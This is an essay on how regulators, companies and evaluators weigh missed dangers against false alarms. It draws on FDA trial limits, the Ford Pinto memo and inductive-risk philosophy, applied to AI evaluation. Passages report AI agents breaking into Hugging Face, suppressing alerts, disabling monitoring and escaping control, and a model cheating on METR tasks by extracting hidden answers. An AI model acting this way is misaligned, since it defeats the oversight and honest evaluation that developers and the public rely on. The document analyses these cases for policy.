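A regulator can approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. Approving a useless drug is the counterpart of a missed danger in an AI model, because patients suffer side effects for nothing. Rejecting a good drug is the counterpart of a false alarm. (Statisticians call the approval of a useless drug a "false positive", which makes the two easy to confuse.)

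### What the 2.5% limit means

In a typical trial, half the patients take the new drug and half take a placebo or the existing treatment. Even if the drug does nothing, the patients who take it will sometimes do better by luck. By convention, the result must be so favourable that a useless drug would do as well at most 2.5% of the time. Companies usually report this standard as 5%, because their tests also count equally large differences in the wrong direction.

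*Power* is the chance that a trial detects a drug that works as well as the trial's designers expect. It is conventionally set at about 80%, so about a fifth of such drugs fail their trials. Enrolling more patients raises the power without changing the 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug passes.

Neither figure is the share of approved drugs that are useless, which also depends on how many of the drugs tested work. Suppose 1,000 drugs go into trials with 80% power. If half of them work, about 400 good drugs and 12 useless ones pass, so 3% of those that pass are useless. If only 100 work, 80 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, and the share rises to 22%.

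### What the limit would be if it reflected the harm

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the limit should be if regulators weighed the harm from both errors. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method for 25 leading causes of death in a working-paper version with the same title. They note that the conventional figures came from manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences from denying a dying patient a good drug.

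They measure harm per patient on a scale from 0, no loss of health, to 1, death. The harm from rejecting a good drug is the severity of the disease:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

A year lived with a disability counts for between 0 and 1, depending on how bad the disability is. Applying the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment gives 0.07, and they use this as the harm from approving a useless drug for any disease. They also count harm during the trial, since some volunteers may be taking a useless drug and a longer trial delays a good one for everybody else. They assume a 50% chance that the drug works, then look for the combination of trial size and cut-off that does the least harm on average.

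| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from rejecting a good drug | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Harm from approving a useless drug | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Loss ratio | 0.1 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Best trial size (patients per group) | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Best limit on approving a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance of rejecting a good drug | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The direction of the result for pancreatic cancer is convincing, because patients who will otherwise die soon lose little by trying a drug that fails. The exact figure is much less certain. If the chance that the drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best limit rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, and a useless drug would be more likely than not to pass. The method also counts the full severity of the disease as the loss from rejecting a good drug, as if every effective drug were a cure. If the drug relieved only a tenth of the harm from pancreatic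 cancer, the best limit in a trial of the same size would be about 8%.

### One limit, many loss ratios

The calculation also works backwards, from a limit to the loss ratio that would justify it. Give each trial result a score, the drug's measured advantage divided by the typical size of chance variation. A useless drug scores 0 on average. Let *d* be the average score of an effective drug, and let R again be the loss ratio. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the best cut-off is

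d / 2 + ln(R) / d.

When the two errors are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. A higher R raises the cut-off.

The 2.5% limit fixes the cut-off at 1.96. In a trial with 90% power, d is 3.24, which makes R about 3. A regulator that chose this limit by weighing harms would therefore consider approving a useless drug three times as bad as rejecting a good one. But d depends on the size of the trial, so the same limit implies other ratios elsewhere:

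| Power of the trial | Loss ratio implied by the 2.5% limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8 to 1 |
| 80% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 95% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 98% | 0.8 to 1 |

A trial for a common disease may enroll enough volunteers to reach 98% power, while a trial for a rare one may reach only 50%. If the same limit applies to both, the regulator acts as though rejecting a good drug mattered far less for the rare disease, however deadly it is. The ratio also depends on how likely the drug is to work. If only one candidate in five works, the 3 to 1 ratio at 90% power falls to 0.75 to 1.

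Someone who compared only the published limits for prostate cancer would get the FDA's error preference backwards. Montazerhodjat and Lo call the FDA's 2.5% too "aggressive" because their best limit is 1.2%. But a ratio of 3 to 1 gives more weight to bad approvals than their 1.4 to 1 does. Their limit is lower because their trial is much bigger, which reduces both errors. In a trial of conventional size, with 1,345 patients in each group, their ratio would give a limit of about 4%, above the FDA's 2.5%.

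The agency's interests may also raise its ratio. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece, argues that newspapers can find the victims of a bad approval, while people who die for lack of a rejected drug lie in an "invisible graveyard".

### Companies respond to the limit

A known limit influences which drugs companies test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that pays for trials and earns a reward if the FDA approves its drug, whether or not the drug works. If the final trials cost $50 million, the paper's figure, a company testing a drug it knows to be useless can expect to profit at a 2.5% limit only if approval is worth more than $2 billion. At a 27.9% limit, approval need only be worth about $180 million. The paper acknowledges that fear of lawsuits and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs would deter some companies.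 Still, a looser limit for pancreatic cancer could attract worse drugs, and the 50% chance of success assumed in setting that limit would then be too high. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019), which proposes limits that vary between trials, gives a similar warning.

Companies might also adjust their results. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for signs of this in ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest public registry of medical trials. They collected 12,621 results on the main outcomes of 4,977 drug trials, both phase II trials, which are usually small, and the larger phase III trials on which the FDA mainly relies. They converted every result to a score like the one above and examined how the scores were distributed around 1.96.

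If companies were nudging near misses over the line, there would be a narrow spike just above it. Adda and colleagues found none, although researchers have found such spikes in academic journals in several fields. (They left out one company, Colgate Palmolive, which had reported exactly 5% for 137 of its 150 results, apparently by mistake. Including it would have created a spike.)

In phase III trials by smaller companies, results became abruptly more common at the significance threshold and stayed more common above it, as we would expect if companies left some failures unreported. The ten largest companies' results also showed a jump, but it was small enough to be due to chance. There was no jump in results on secondary outcomes, which matter much less for approval, so a financial motive is more plausible.

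Industry trials also succeeded suspiciously often in phase III. Their share of significant results rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III, while the share in trials run by universities and public bodies stayed at about 35%. One innocent explanation is that companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II. To see how much this *selective continuation* explains, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how a phase II score affected the chance of continuing to phase III, then calculated how many phase III successes that selection alone would produce.

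| Sponsor | Rise in significant results | Share explained by selective continuation | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 85% | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 29% | 18.4 points |

Chance could easily explain the 3.4 points but not the 18.4. Smaller companies continued more of their weak drugs, perhaps because they had fewer alternatives, so they should have had more phase III failures than they reported. They may also have less reputation to lose if someone exposes them.

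The unexplained part is not a direct measure of dishonesty, because the method assumes that a drug should score about as well in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. An effective drug scores higher in a larger trial, while a drug that got through phase II by luck tends to do worse in phase III. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger. But the jump at the significance threshold doesn't depend on that assumption, and it appears most clearly among the same companies.

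### How well the defences work

A company that must register a trial before starting it can't easily hide a failure or pick a new main outcome afterwards. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) compares 3,604 trials registered by their start date with 1,206 registered later. Results in the late group were 54% more common just above the significance threshold than just below it, while the early group showed no detectable jump there. Trials registered very late accounted for most of the difference.

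Honest sponsors may be more likely to register on time, which could explain the difference. Decker and Ottaviani could not assign trials to register early or late, but the difference persisted when they controlled for each sponsor's general tendencies and other features of the trials. They also cite research on economics experiments, where registration alone made no difference but a complete plan for analysing the data did. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't require such a plan, and sponsors can edit their entries, though the old versions stay available.

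Many trials have an outside committee monitor the data, or keep doctors and patients from knowing who is taking the drug. Decker and Ottaviani found that neither practice had a detectable effect on the step once they controlled for registration. Both may still prevent other kinds of bias, such as doctors giving better ratings to patients they know are on the new drug.

Access to data is the weakest of these defences because the authorities hardly enforce it. Sponsors of most drug trials must post results within a year of collecting the main data, and the law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. Yet only 43.5% of the trials Decker and Ottaviani considered had reported any results. By April 2023 the FDA had issued four notices of non-compliance and no fines. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that, for drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024,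 sponsors still took longer than a year on average to post results. The clean pattern among trials registered on time therefore comes from sponsors who chose to report.

None of these measures stops a company from openly choosing an easy test. It can register a trial that compares its drug with one doctors no longer use, publish everything, and stay within the 2.5% limit. Two senior FDA officials acknowledged in 2026 that critics had faulted the agency for allowing such comparisons.

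### The FDA's move to a single trial

The officials were Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, and Martin Makary, then the agency's commissioner. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally require one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory findings on how the drug works, instead of the two trials it had historically relied on. By their figures, requiring a second trial cuts the chance of a useless drug passing from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, because the drug would have to pass both trials by chance. Dropping the second trial therefore makes that error about 40 times as likely, before accounting for any useless drugs that the confirmatory evidence screens out.

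The second trial also rejects good drugs. Suppose each trial has 90% power and half of 1,000 candidates work:

| Rule | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 12.5 | 50 |
| Two trials | 0.3 | 95 |

The second trial prevents about 12 bad approvals and causes 45 wrongful rejections, so it is worth requiring only if a bad approval is at least 3.7 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. If only 100 of the 1,000 drugs work, the trial prevents about 22 bad approvals and causes 9 wrongful rejections. It is then worth requiring even if a bad approval is only half as bad as a wrongful rejection. These calculations leave out the delay and the cost of the trial, which Prasad and Makary put at $30 million to $150 million.

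Their main argument is about probability. They say two trials made sense when companies tested substances with little idea of how they worked, but today's candidates come with much better biological evidence. They deny that the FDA is relaxing its standards. An agency that had become more concerned about rejecting effective drugs could have adopted the same rule, and their article does not give the relative weight of the two errors, so readers cannot tell which reason led to it. Montazerhodjat and Lo had proposed that a board of patients' representatives estimate how much harm each error does, while FDA officials kept the final decision so that no party could exploit the estimates.

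The change is smaller in practice than it sounds. The law has allowed approval on one trial since 1997, and Kaplan found that drugs approved since 2017 most often had one supporting study. AJMC, a medical news outlet, points out that the new default mostly affects drugs for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs already often needed only one trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo's case for leniency is weakest for some of these common diseases, such as diabetes, for which their best limit is 1.3% in a single trial with nearly 2,400 patients in each group.

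Companies may want firmer commitments than the FDA does. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that drug developers want predictable rules because trials are expensive, while the FDA prefers flexibility. Prasad and Makary likewise reserved the right to require a second trial, such as when a drug's mechanism is unclear.

Both men have since left their posts, and by December the FDA was again under an acting commissioner, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. The agency put the policy into revised draft guidance in June, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. Europe's regulator has accepted single trials since 2001, but it asks for statistical evidence "considerably stronger" than the usual 5%. This stricter standard makes up for some of the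 protection a second trial would have given.

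## Ford's written cost-benefit analysis and the penalty for stating a price

A company that writes down what it would pay to prevent a death risks criticism, as a central bank does when it publishes its weights, and also a lawsuit in which the other side shows the document to a jury. The best-known such document is a 1973 Ford memorandum that compared the cost of safer fuel systems with the value of the lives they would save. Much of what people believe about the memorandum is wrong, but its reputation is still a warning to any company thinking of publishing a loss ratio.

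### What Ford calculated

American regulators were considering a rule to limit fuel leaks when a vehicle rolls over. Ford estimated what would happen if manufacturers added an $11 part to 12.5 million cars and light trucks. A magazine later printed the figures, in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
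| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the part** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137 million** |

By these figures, the part would cost about 2.8 times as much as it saved. Because Ford wrote down every value, a critic can calculate what change would reverse the result. If the other values stayed the same, the part would be worth fitting if Ford valued preventing a death at about $690,000.

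The same preference can be written as a loss ratio. If only deaths are counted, fitting a part that turns out to be unnecessary wastes $11, and omitting one that would have saved a life loses $200,000. The ratio is about 18,000 to 1, so the part is worth fitting if it has more than a 1 in 18,000 chance of saving a life. Ford's figures put that chance at about 1 in 69,000 per vehicle. A ratio of 18,000 to 1 sounds extremely cautious and $200,000 for a life sounds callous, although both express the same price.

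### What the popular account gets wrong

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz, corrects the popular account that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to compensate people burned in its Pinto than to fix the car. The Pinto was a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could puncture it.

Ford wrote the memorandum for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to argue against the proposed rule. The $200,000 was based on NHTSA's figures. The memorandum dealt with rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered all manufacturers' vehicles. It estimated losses to society, not what Ford would pay in damages. It came too late to influence the Pinto's original design, since the car had gone on sale in 1970.

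Schwartz still thought it plausible, from the trial record, that Ford had rejected about $9 worth of improvements to the Pinto because of their cost, knowing that this would increase the risk of deaths. He found that the Pinto's overall fire record was about average for all cars, but it did somewhat worse than other small cars in fatal fires after rear-end collisions.

The publicity badly harmed Ford. In 1974, NHTSA had found too little evidence to justify a defect investigation. It opened one in August 1977, the day after a press conference about a Mother Jones article on the Pinto, and Ford recalled 1.5 million cars the following June. The memorandum was only part of the publicity, though. The article also claimed that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people, while NHTSA counted 27 deaths in rear-end crashes with fires. Indiana then prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide over another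 crash. According to the law professor Richard Epstein, Ford got the trial moved about fifty miles because of the danger of local prejudice. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

### The cost report in the Grimshaw case

In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. Ford appealed and lost.

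The cost report that the appeal court called "highly relevant" was not the 1973 memorandum. It was a report from April 1971 that recommended waiting from 1974 until 1976 to add protection to the fuel tanks of Ford's cars, which would save $20.9 million. The protection cost $4 to $8 per car. Tamura (1981), in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, wrote for the court that there was evidence of "a cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". (The court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that had won at trial, so its opinion is not a neutral history.)

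As the court described it, the 1971 report set out what Ford would save but did not mention a value for the lives at risk. The 1973 memorandum included the public's losses, whatever one thinks of its figures. An AI developer's declaration could resemble either document. A ratio based on the developer's own lost sales and legal bills would be much like the 1971 report, and a jury would have good reason to dislike it.

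Ford also disputed what a company must know before a jury can punish it. It objected that the trial judge had let jurors infer malice from conscious disregard of the "possible results" of its conduct. Ford argued that this standard would condemn almost every design decision, because a safer design is almost always possible. Tamura agreed that the accurate test was disregard of the *probability* of injury, but he thought the wording had done no harm in this case.

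That distinction could help an AI developer. If it declares a ratio of 99 to 1 and releases a model with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, it has knowingly accepted a possibility of disaster but has not, in ordinary language, disregarded a probability. The defence is weaker when a company takes a small risk many times. The chance of a fatal fire in any one car may be tiny, but some deaths are almost certain across hundreds of thousands of cars. In the same way, a developer whose filter misses one dangerous answer in six should expect some to get through if enough people try.

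### Whether jurors punish the calculation

The verdict against Ford doesn't show whether the jury punished the company for weighing costs against lives or for selling a dangerous car. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tried to separate these motives with an experiment. He was responding to cases such as one in 1999, when a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi attributes that award partly to the company's explicit analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes.

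Viscusi asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to each consider a scenario about a car accident. The scenarios varied in whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. He found that systematic analysis of risks and costs made punitive awards more frequent, and that even a sound analysis did not make them less likely.

Companies that followed government agencies' procedures and put a higher value on life faced larger penalties. *Corporate Risk Analysis* explains this as *anchoring*, in which jurors use a number they have heard as a starting point for their own. Suppose two car makers each reject a safety feature that costs $15 million per life saved. One values a life at $1 million and the other at $10 million. The second will have accepted many safety features that the first rejected, so its cars are probably safer. But if jurors anchor on the company's figure, the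 second will pay more when somebody dies.

An AI developer might face the same perverse incentive. A developer that declared a ratio of 999 to 1 would be promising far more caution than a rival that declared 9 to 1, but a jury might take the larger number as a measure of how bad the company knew a miss would be. The experiment does not test this directly, because its companies were car makers and a ratio has no dollar figure for jurors to anchor on.

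MacCoun replied in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review*, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, that the finding "should not surprise us" given the uproar over the Pinto. He described the uproar as a reaction to the revelation that Ford had rejected an $11 change to each Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis. Schwartz had corrected that account nine years earlier. If a law review could still repeat it, a developer can't count on the public to read the details of a declaration.

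Later work mostly supports the finding, but much of it comes from Viscusi and his collaborators. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi reports another experiment in which mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost. The size of the awards depended on how the analysis was presented at trial, which suggests that a company's explanation can make some difference. Real jurors also deliberate together, and deliberation made awards larger and more variable in experiments collected in a book by Viscusi, Cass Sunstein and three colleagues.

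Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* challenged a related study by Viscusi and Reid Hastie, which had argued that juries set punitive damages badly because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was more likely once it has happened. Lempert thought their evidence made a poor case for changing the system. His criticism does not concern the experiment on risk analysis, and no independent replication of that experiment appears to be available.

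If hindsight bias does affect juries, developers have a reason to keep written records. After a disaster, a 0.5% risk may seem to have been obvious. A dated estimate, with a ratio declared in advance, would at least show how the decision looked at the time.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state is suing for unfair competition,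 which in California covers misleading business practices, and for public nuisance.

Some of California's evidence against OpenAI comes from the company's own publications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that its detailed reports were part of a transparent effort to address it. A company reading this exchange could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

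But California also complains about what OpenAI did not publish. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, and Florida's complaint accuses its chief executive of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". No court has yet decided these allegations, but they show that withholding information also carries legal risks.

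Other companies besides OpenAI face such claims. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups also sue Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

### What a published ratio would add

Whether an attack was foreseeable depends on how likely the developer should have thought it was. A loss ratio contains no information about that likelihood, but test results, incident reports and internal estimates do. A court can order a company to hand over these records whether or not it has published a ratio. When Anthropic or Meta writes that it could not rule out a danger, it already gives a future plaintiff evidence that it knew about the danger.

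A ratio would matter more if the court also had the developer's estimate of the danger. Suppose a developer declares a ratio of 49 to 1, which makes its break-even probability 2%. If it had put the danger at 1% before releasing a model, the ratio would support its claim that it weighed the risk and followed its own standard. The opposing lawyer could still tell the jury that the company knowingly took a 1-in-100 chance with other people's lives. If it had put the danger at 5%, it would have broken its own rule, and the declaration would make this very easy to prove. The company could then face serious trouble under California's law on misleading business practices, because the ratio would look like a false assurance to the public.

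Negligence law gives some support for treating the calculation as evidence of care. Viscusi points out that the standard tests for negligence centre on balancing risk against cost. In the usual formulation, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A developer can hardly apply that test without comparing the two errors, but if Viscusi is right, jurors may punish companies for putting such a comparison in writing.

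The financial stakes in California's suit are hard to estimate. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. But the state may count violations differently, and it also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and obey court orders about how it operates.

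### Possible remedies

A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using a good-faith declaration as proof of malice or recklessness. But some declarations would themselves be reckless. A developer could, for example, announce a ratio of 2 to 1 for biological weapons and then claim protection for having been honest. A narrower law could protect only ratios that count the public's losses, and still let plaintiffs use test results, estimates and internal messages. That version seems the most promising, since it would protect the declared ratio without hiding what the company knew. Courts would still have to decide what good faith means, and a cautious company might stay silent until they did.

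Judges could instead instruct jurors that weighing costs against risks is lawful and often desirable. This would be easy but may not work, because Viscusi found in a second experiment that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions.

Another option is to let judges set punitive damages. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors and were less inclined to insist on zero risk. The Grimshaw case supports this up to a point, since the judge cut the punitive award by 97%. But it was also a judge who wrote the passage condemning Ford for balancing lives against profits. The change would also take a moral judgement about corporate conduct away from ordinary citizens, who bear much of the risk.

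Some reformers would go further and abolish punitive damages against companies in safety cases. The main objection, which Tamura gave in 1981, is that a manufacturer may find it more profitable to pay compensation than to fix a defect. Ford expected to save $20.9 million by waiting, enough to pay eight compensatory awards the size of Grimshaw's. Abolition also would not protect OpenAI from California's claims for civil penalties and profits.

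A regulator could set the ratio, so that a developer would only have to say it had followed the official figure. Ford's experience suggests this may not protect the developer, because Ford used a value of life based on the regulator's figures and the public still blamed Ford for using it. *Corporate Risk Analysis* likewise found that following agency practice did not protect companies. An official ratio would therefore need a law that made compliance a defence, but that law would leave victims without a remedy if the regulator had set the ratio too low.

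Developers could also give their ratios to a regulator in confidence. Officials could then check decisions against the ratios without publicity, but the public could not do the same. The ratios might still become public. Ford wrote its memorandum for a regulator, and Mother Jones got a copy from the plaintiffs in the Grimshaw case before the trial began.

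## Should the estimate of danger be kept apart from the choice of error?

Ford's 1973 memorandum listed the number of deaths a safer part would prevent separately from the value of preventing each death, so a critic could dispute either figure alone. AI developers usually don't separate their estimates from their value judgments. When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence, the rating combined an estimate of what the model could do with a decision to be cautious. A declared loss ratio helps outsiders only if the developer hasn't already built the same caution into the accompanying probability. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s about whether anyone can produce such a probability.

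### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists cannot do their work without judging how bad their mistakes would be. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

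An AI evaluator who reports that a model is safe accepts a hypothesis in this sense. If the evaluator is 98% sure, the report implies that wrongly calling the model safe is at most 49 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, even if the evaluator never considered the ratio.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor about to inject children needs more confidence that the batch is clean than a vet about to inject pet monkeys. If the laboratory reports the probability that the batch is clean, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough. A single verdict of clean or contaminated cannot suit both, and applying the doctor's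 standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet.

The same is true of AI models. In the earlier example with three options, the developer should add safeguards if the probability of danger is above 1.2%, but withhold the model only if it is above 31%. An evaluator who believes the probability is 10% could mislead the developer by reporting either "safe" or "dangerous", since "safe" might lead it to skip the safeguards and "dangerous" might lead it to withhold the model. If the evaluator reports 10% instead, the developer can tell that it should add the safeguards and release the model.

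### Is a probability also something to accept?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities. He still considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that he was assuming a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

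Rudner's answer seems logically weak. A person can be 10% confident that a model is dangerous, and make a single decision on that basis, without believing that 10% is the one correct figure. If an evaluator is torn equally between 5% and 15%, and a missed danger would mean a loss of 100 units, the expected loss from release is 10 units, the same as at a firm 10%. Dressel (2022) similarly argues in *Inductive risk* that an idealised scientist who reasons purely in probabilities need not make value judgements, though sometimes such a scientist should. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, also defends Jeffrey's reply, and argues that letting scientists' values into their conclusions conflicts with principles of scientific ethics.

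Real evaluators have less freedom in how they report than idealised ones. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but revives his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they must report. Suppose a developer's reports use "very unlikely" for anything below 5%. An evaluator whose estimate wavers between 3% and 8% has to choose between that phrase and a weaker one, and either choice favours one error over the other. Reporting "about 5%" would avoid most of the problem.

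### Choices that come before the estimate

Heather Douglas raised a more serious difficulty. By the time scientists report a probability, they have already made many choices that affect it. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examined a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on it. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers and counted the rats with tumours:

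| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram) | Dow, 1978 | For the US environmental regulator, 1980 | For the paper industry, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The seven pathologists who examined the rat livers in 1990 had new standards for classifying growths, but still disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count. Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, and calling them all tumours makes it look more dangerous. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help prevent this bias, but livers from the two higher doses showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise.

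Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh the consequences of error when they make such choices. Wanting a result to be true is still not evidence for it. Her argument is a strong reply to Jeffrey because regulators who receive only the final count cannot apply their own values to the borderline slides.

METR (2026) faced a similar choice in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

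| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure makes a missed danger more likely, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had needed to. Counting it as success makes a false alarm more likely, since stealing an answer does not show that the model could have worked it out. METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. Jeffrey's approach would treat an ambiguous result the same way. A pathologist could do something similar by giving a borderline growth a 40% chance of being a tumour, so that ten such growths would add four to the expected count instead of none or ten.

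METR also said it did not believe the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this verdict on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities but attached no probability to it, so Rudner's question of how strong the evidence had to be still applies.

### How hard to probe

Results that look clear may be ambiguous too. Douglas points out that a study with 50 rats at each dose cannot detect a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, so a dose with no visible effect may still be harmful. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set their limits about 100 times as high as countries that didn't. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the same problem in a competition to predict people's life outcomes from data. The entries scored poorly, and someone had to weigh the harm of wrongly concluding that lives are unpredictable against the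 harm of trusting algorithms too much.

An AI test may find no dangerous ability because the evaluators didn't try hard enough to draw it out. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) warns that unknown prompting techniques could draw out more dangerous behaviour, and recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. But a developer needs to know how far the model's actual ability might exceed the lower bound, and evaluators have to stop testing at some point.

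Suppose that after a first round of tests on a thousand models, evaluators estimate that each has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Another month of testing would expose half of the dangerous models without flagging any safe ones. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the month's delay counts as 0.1 units per model, or 100 units in total.

If the developer would otherwise release all the models, the extra month prevents 10 misses, which is worth the delay only if a miss is more than 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If the developer would otherwise restrict them all, the extra month lets it release the models that pass. This avoids 980 false alarms but allows 10 misses, which is worth the delay only if a miss is less than 88 times as bad as a false alarm. The evaluators should therefore continue if a miss is 20 times as bad, but stop if it is 5 or 200 times as bad.

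So Rudner and Douglas are right that evaluators can't plan their work without some view of how bad each error would be. But in this example the loss ratio affects only how much the evaluators find out. Before the extra month, they should estimate 2% whatever the ratio. They could also leave the decision to others by reporting what another month would cost and what they would probably learn from it. Classifying ambiguous results is more of a problem, because consistently leaning towards one error changes the estimate itself.

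### Training a classifier to avoid one error

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of machine learning, gives another reason to estimate first and apply the error preference afterwards. Engineers often build the preference into training instead. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as diagnosing it in a healthy patient, they might train a diagnostic model with a penalty 99 times as large for misses. The study tested whether this works, using 91,324 chest X-rays and two standard collections of photographs.

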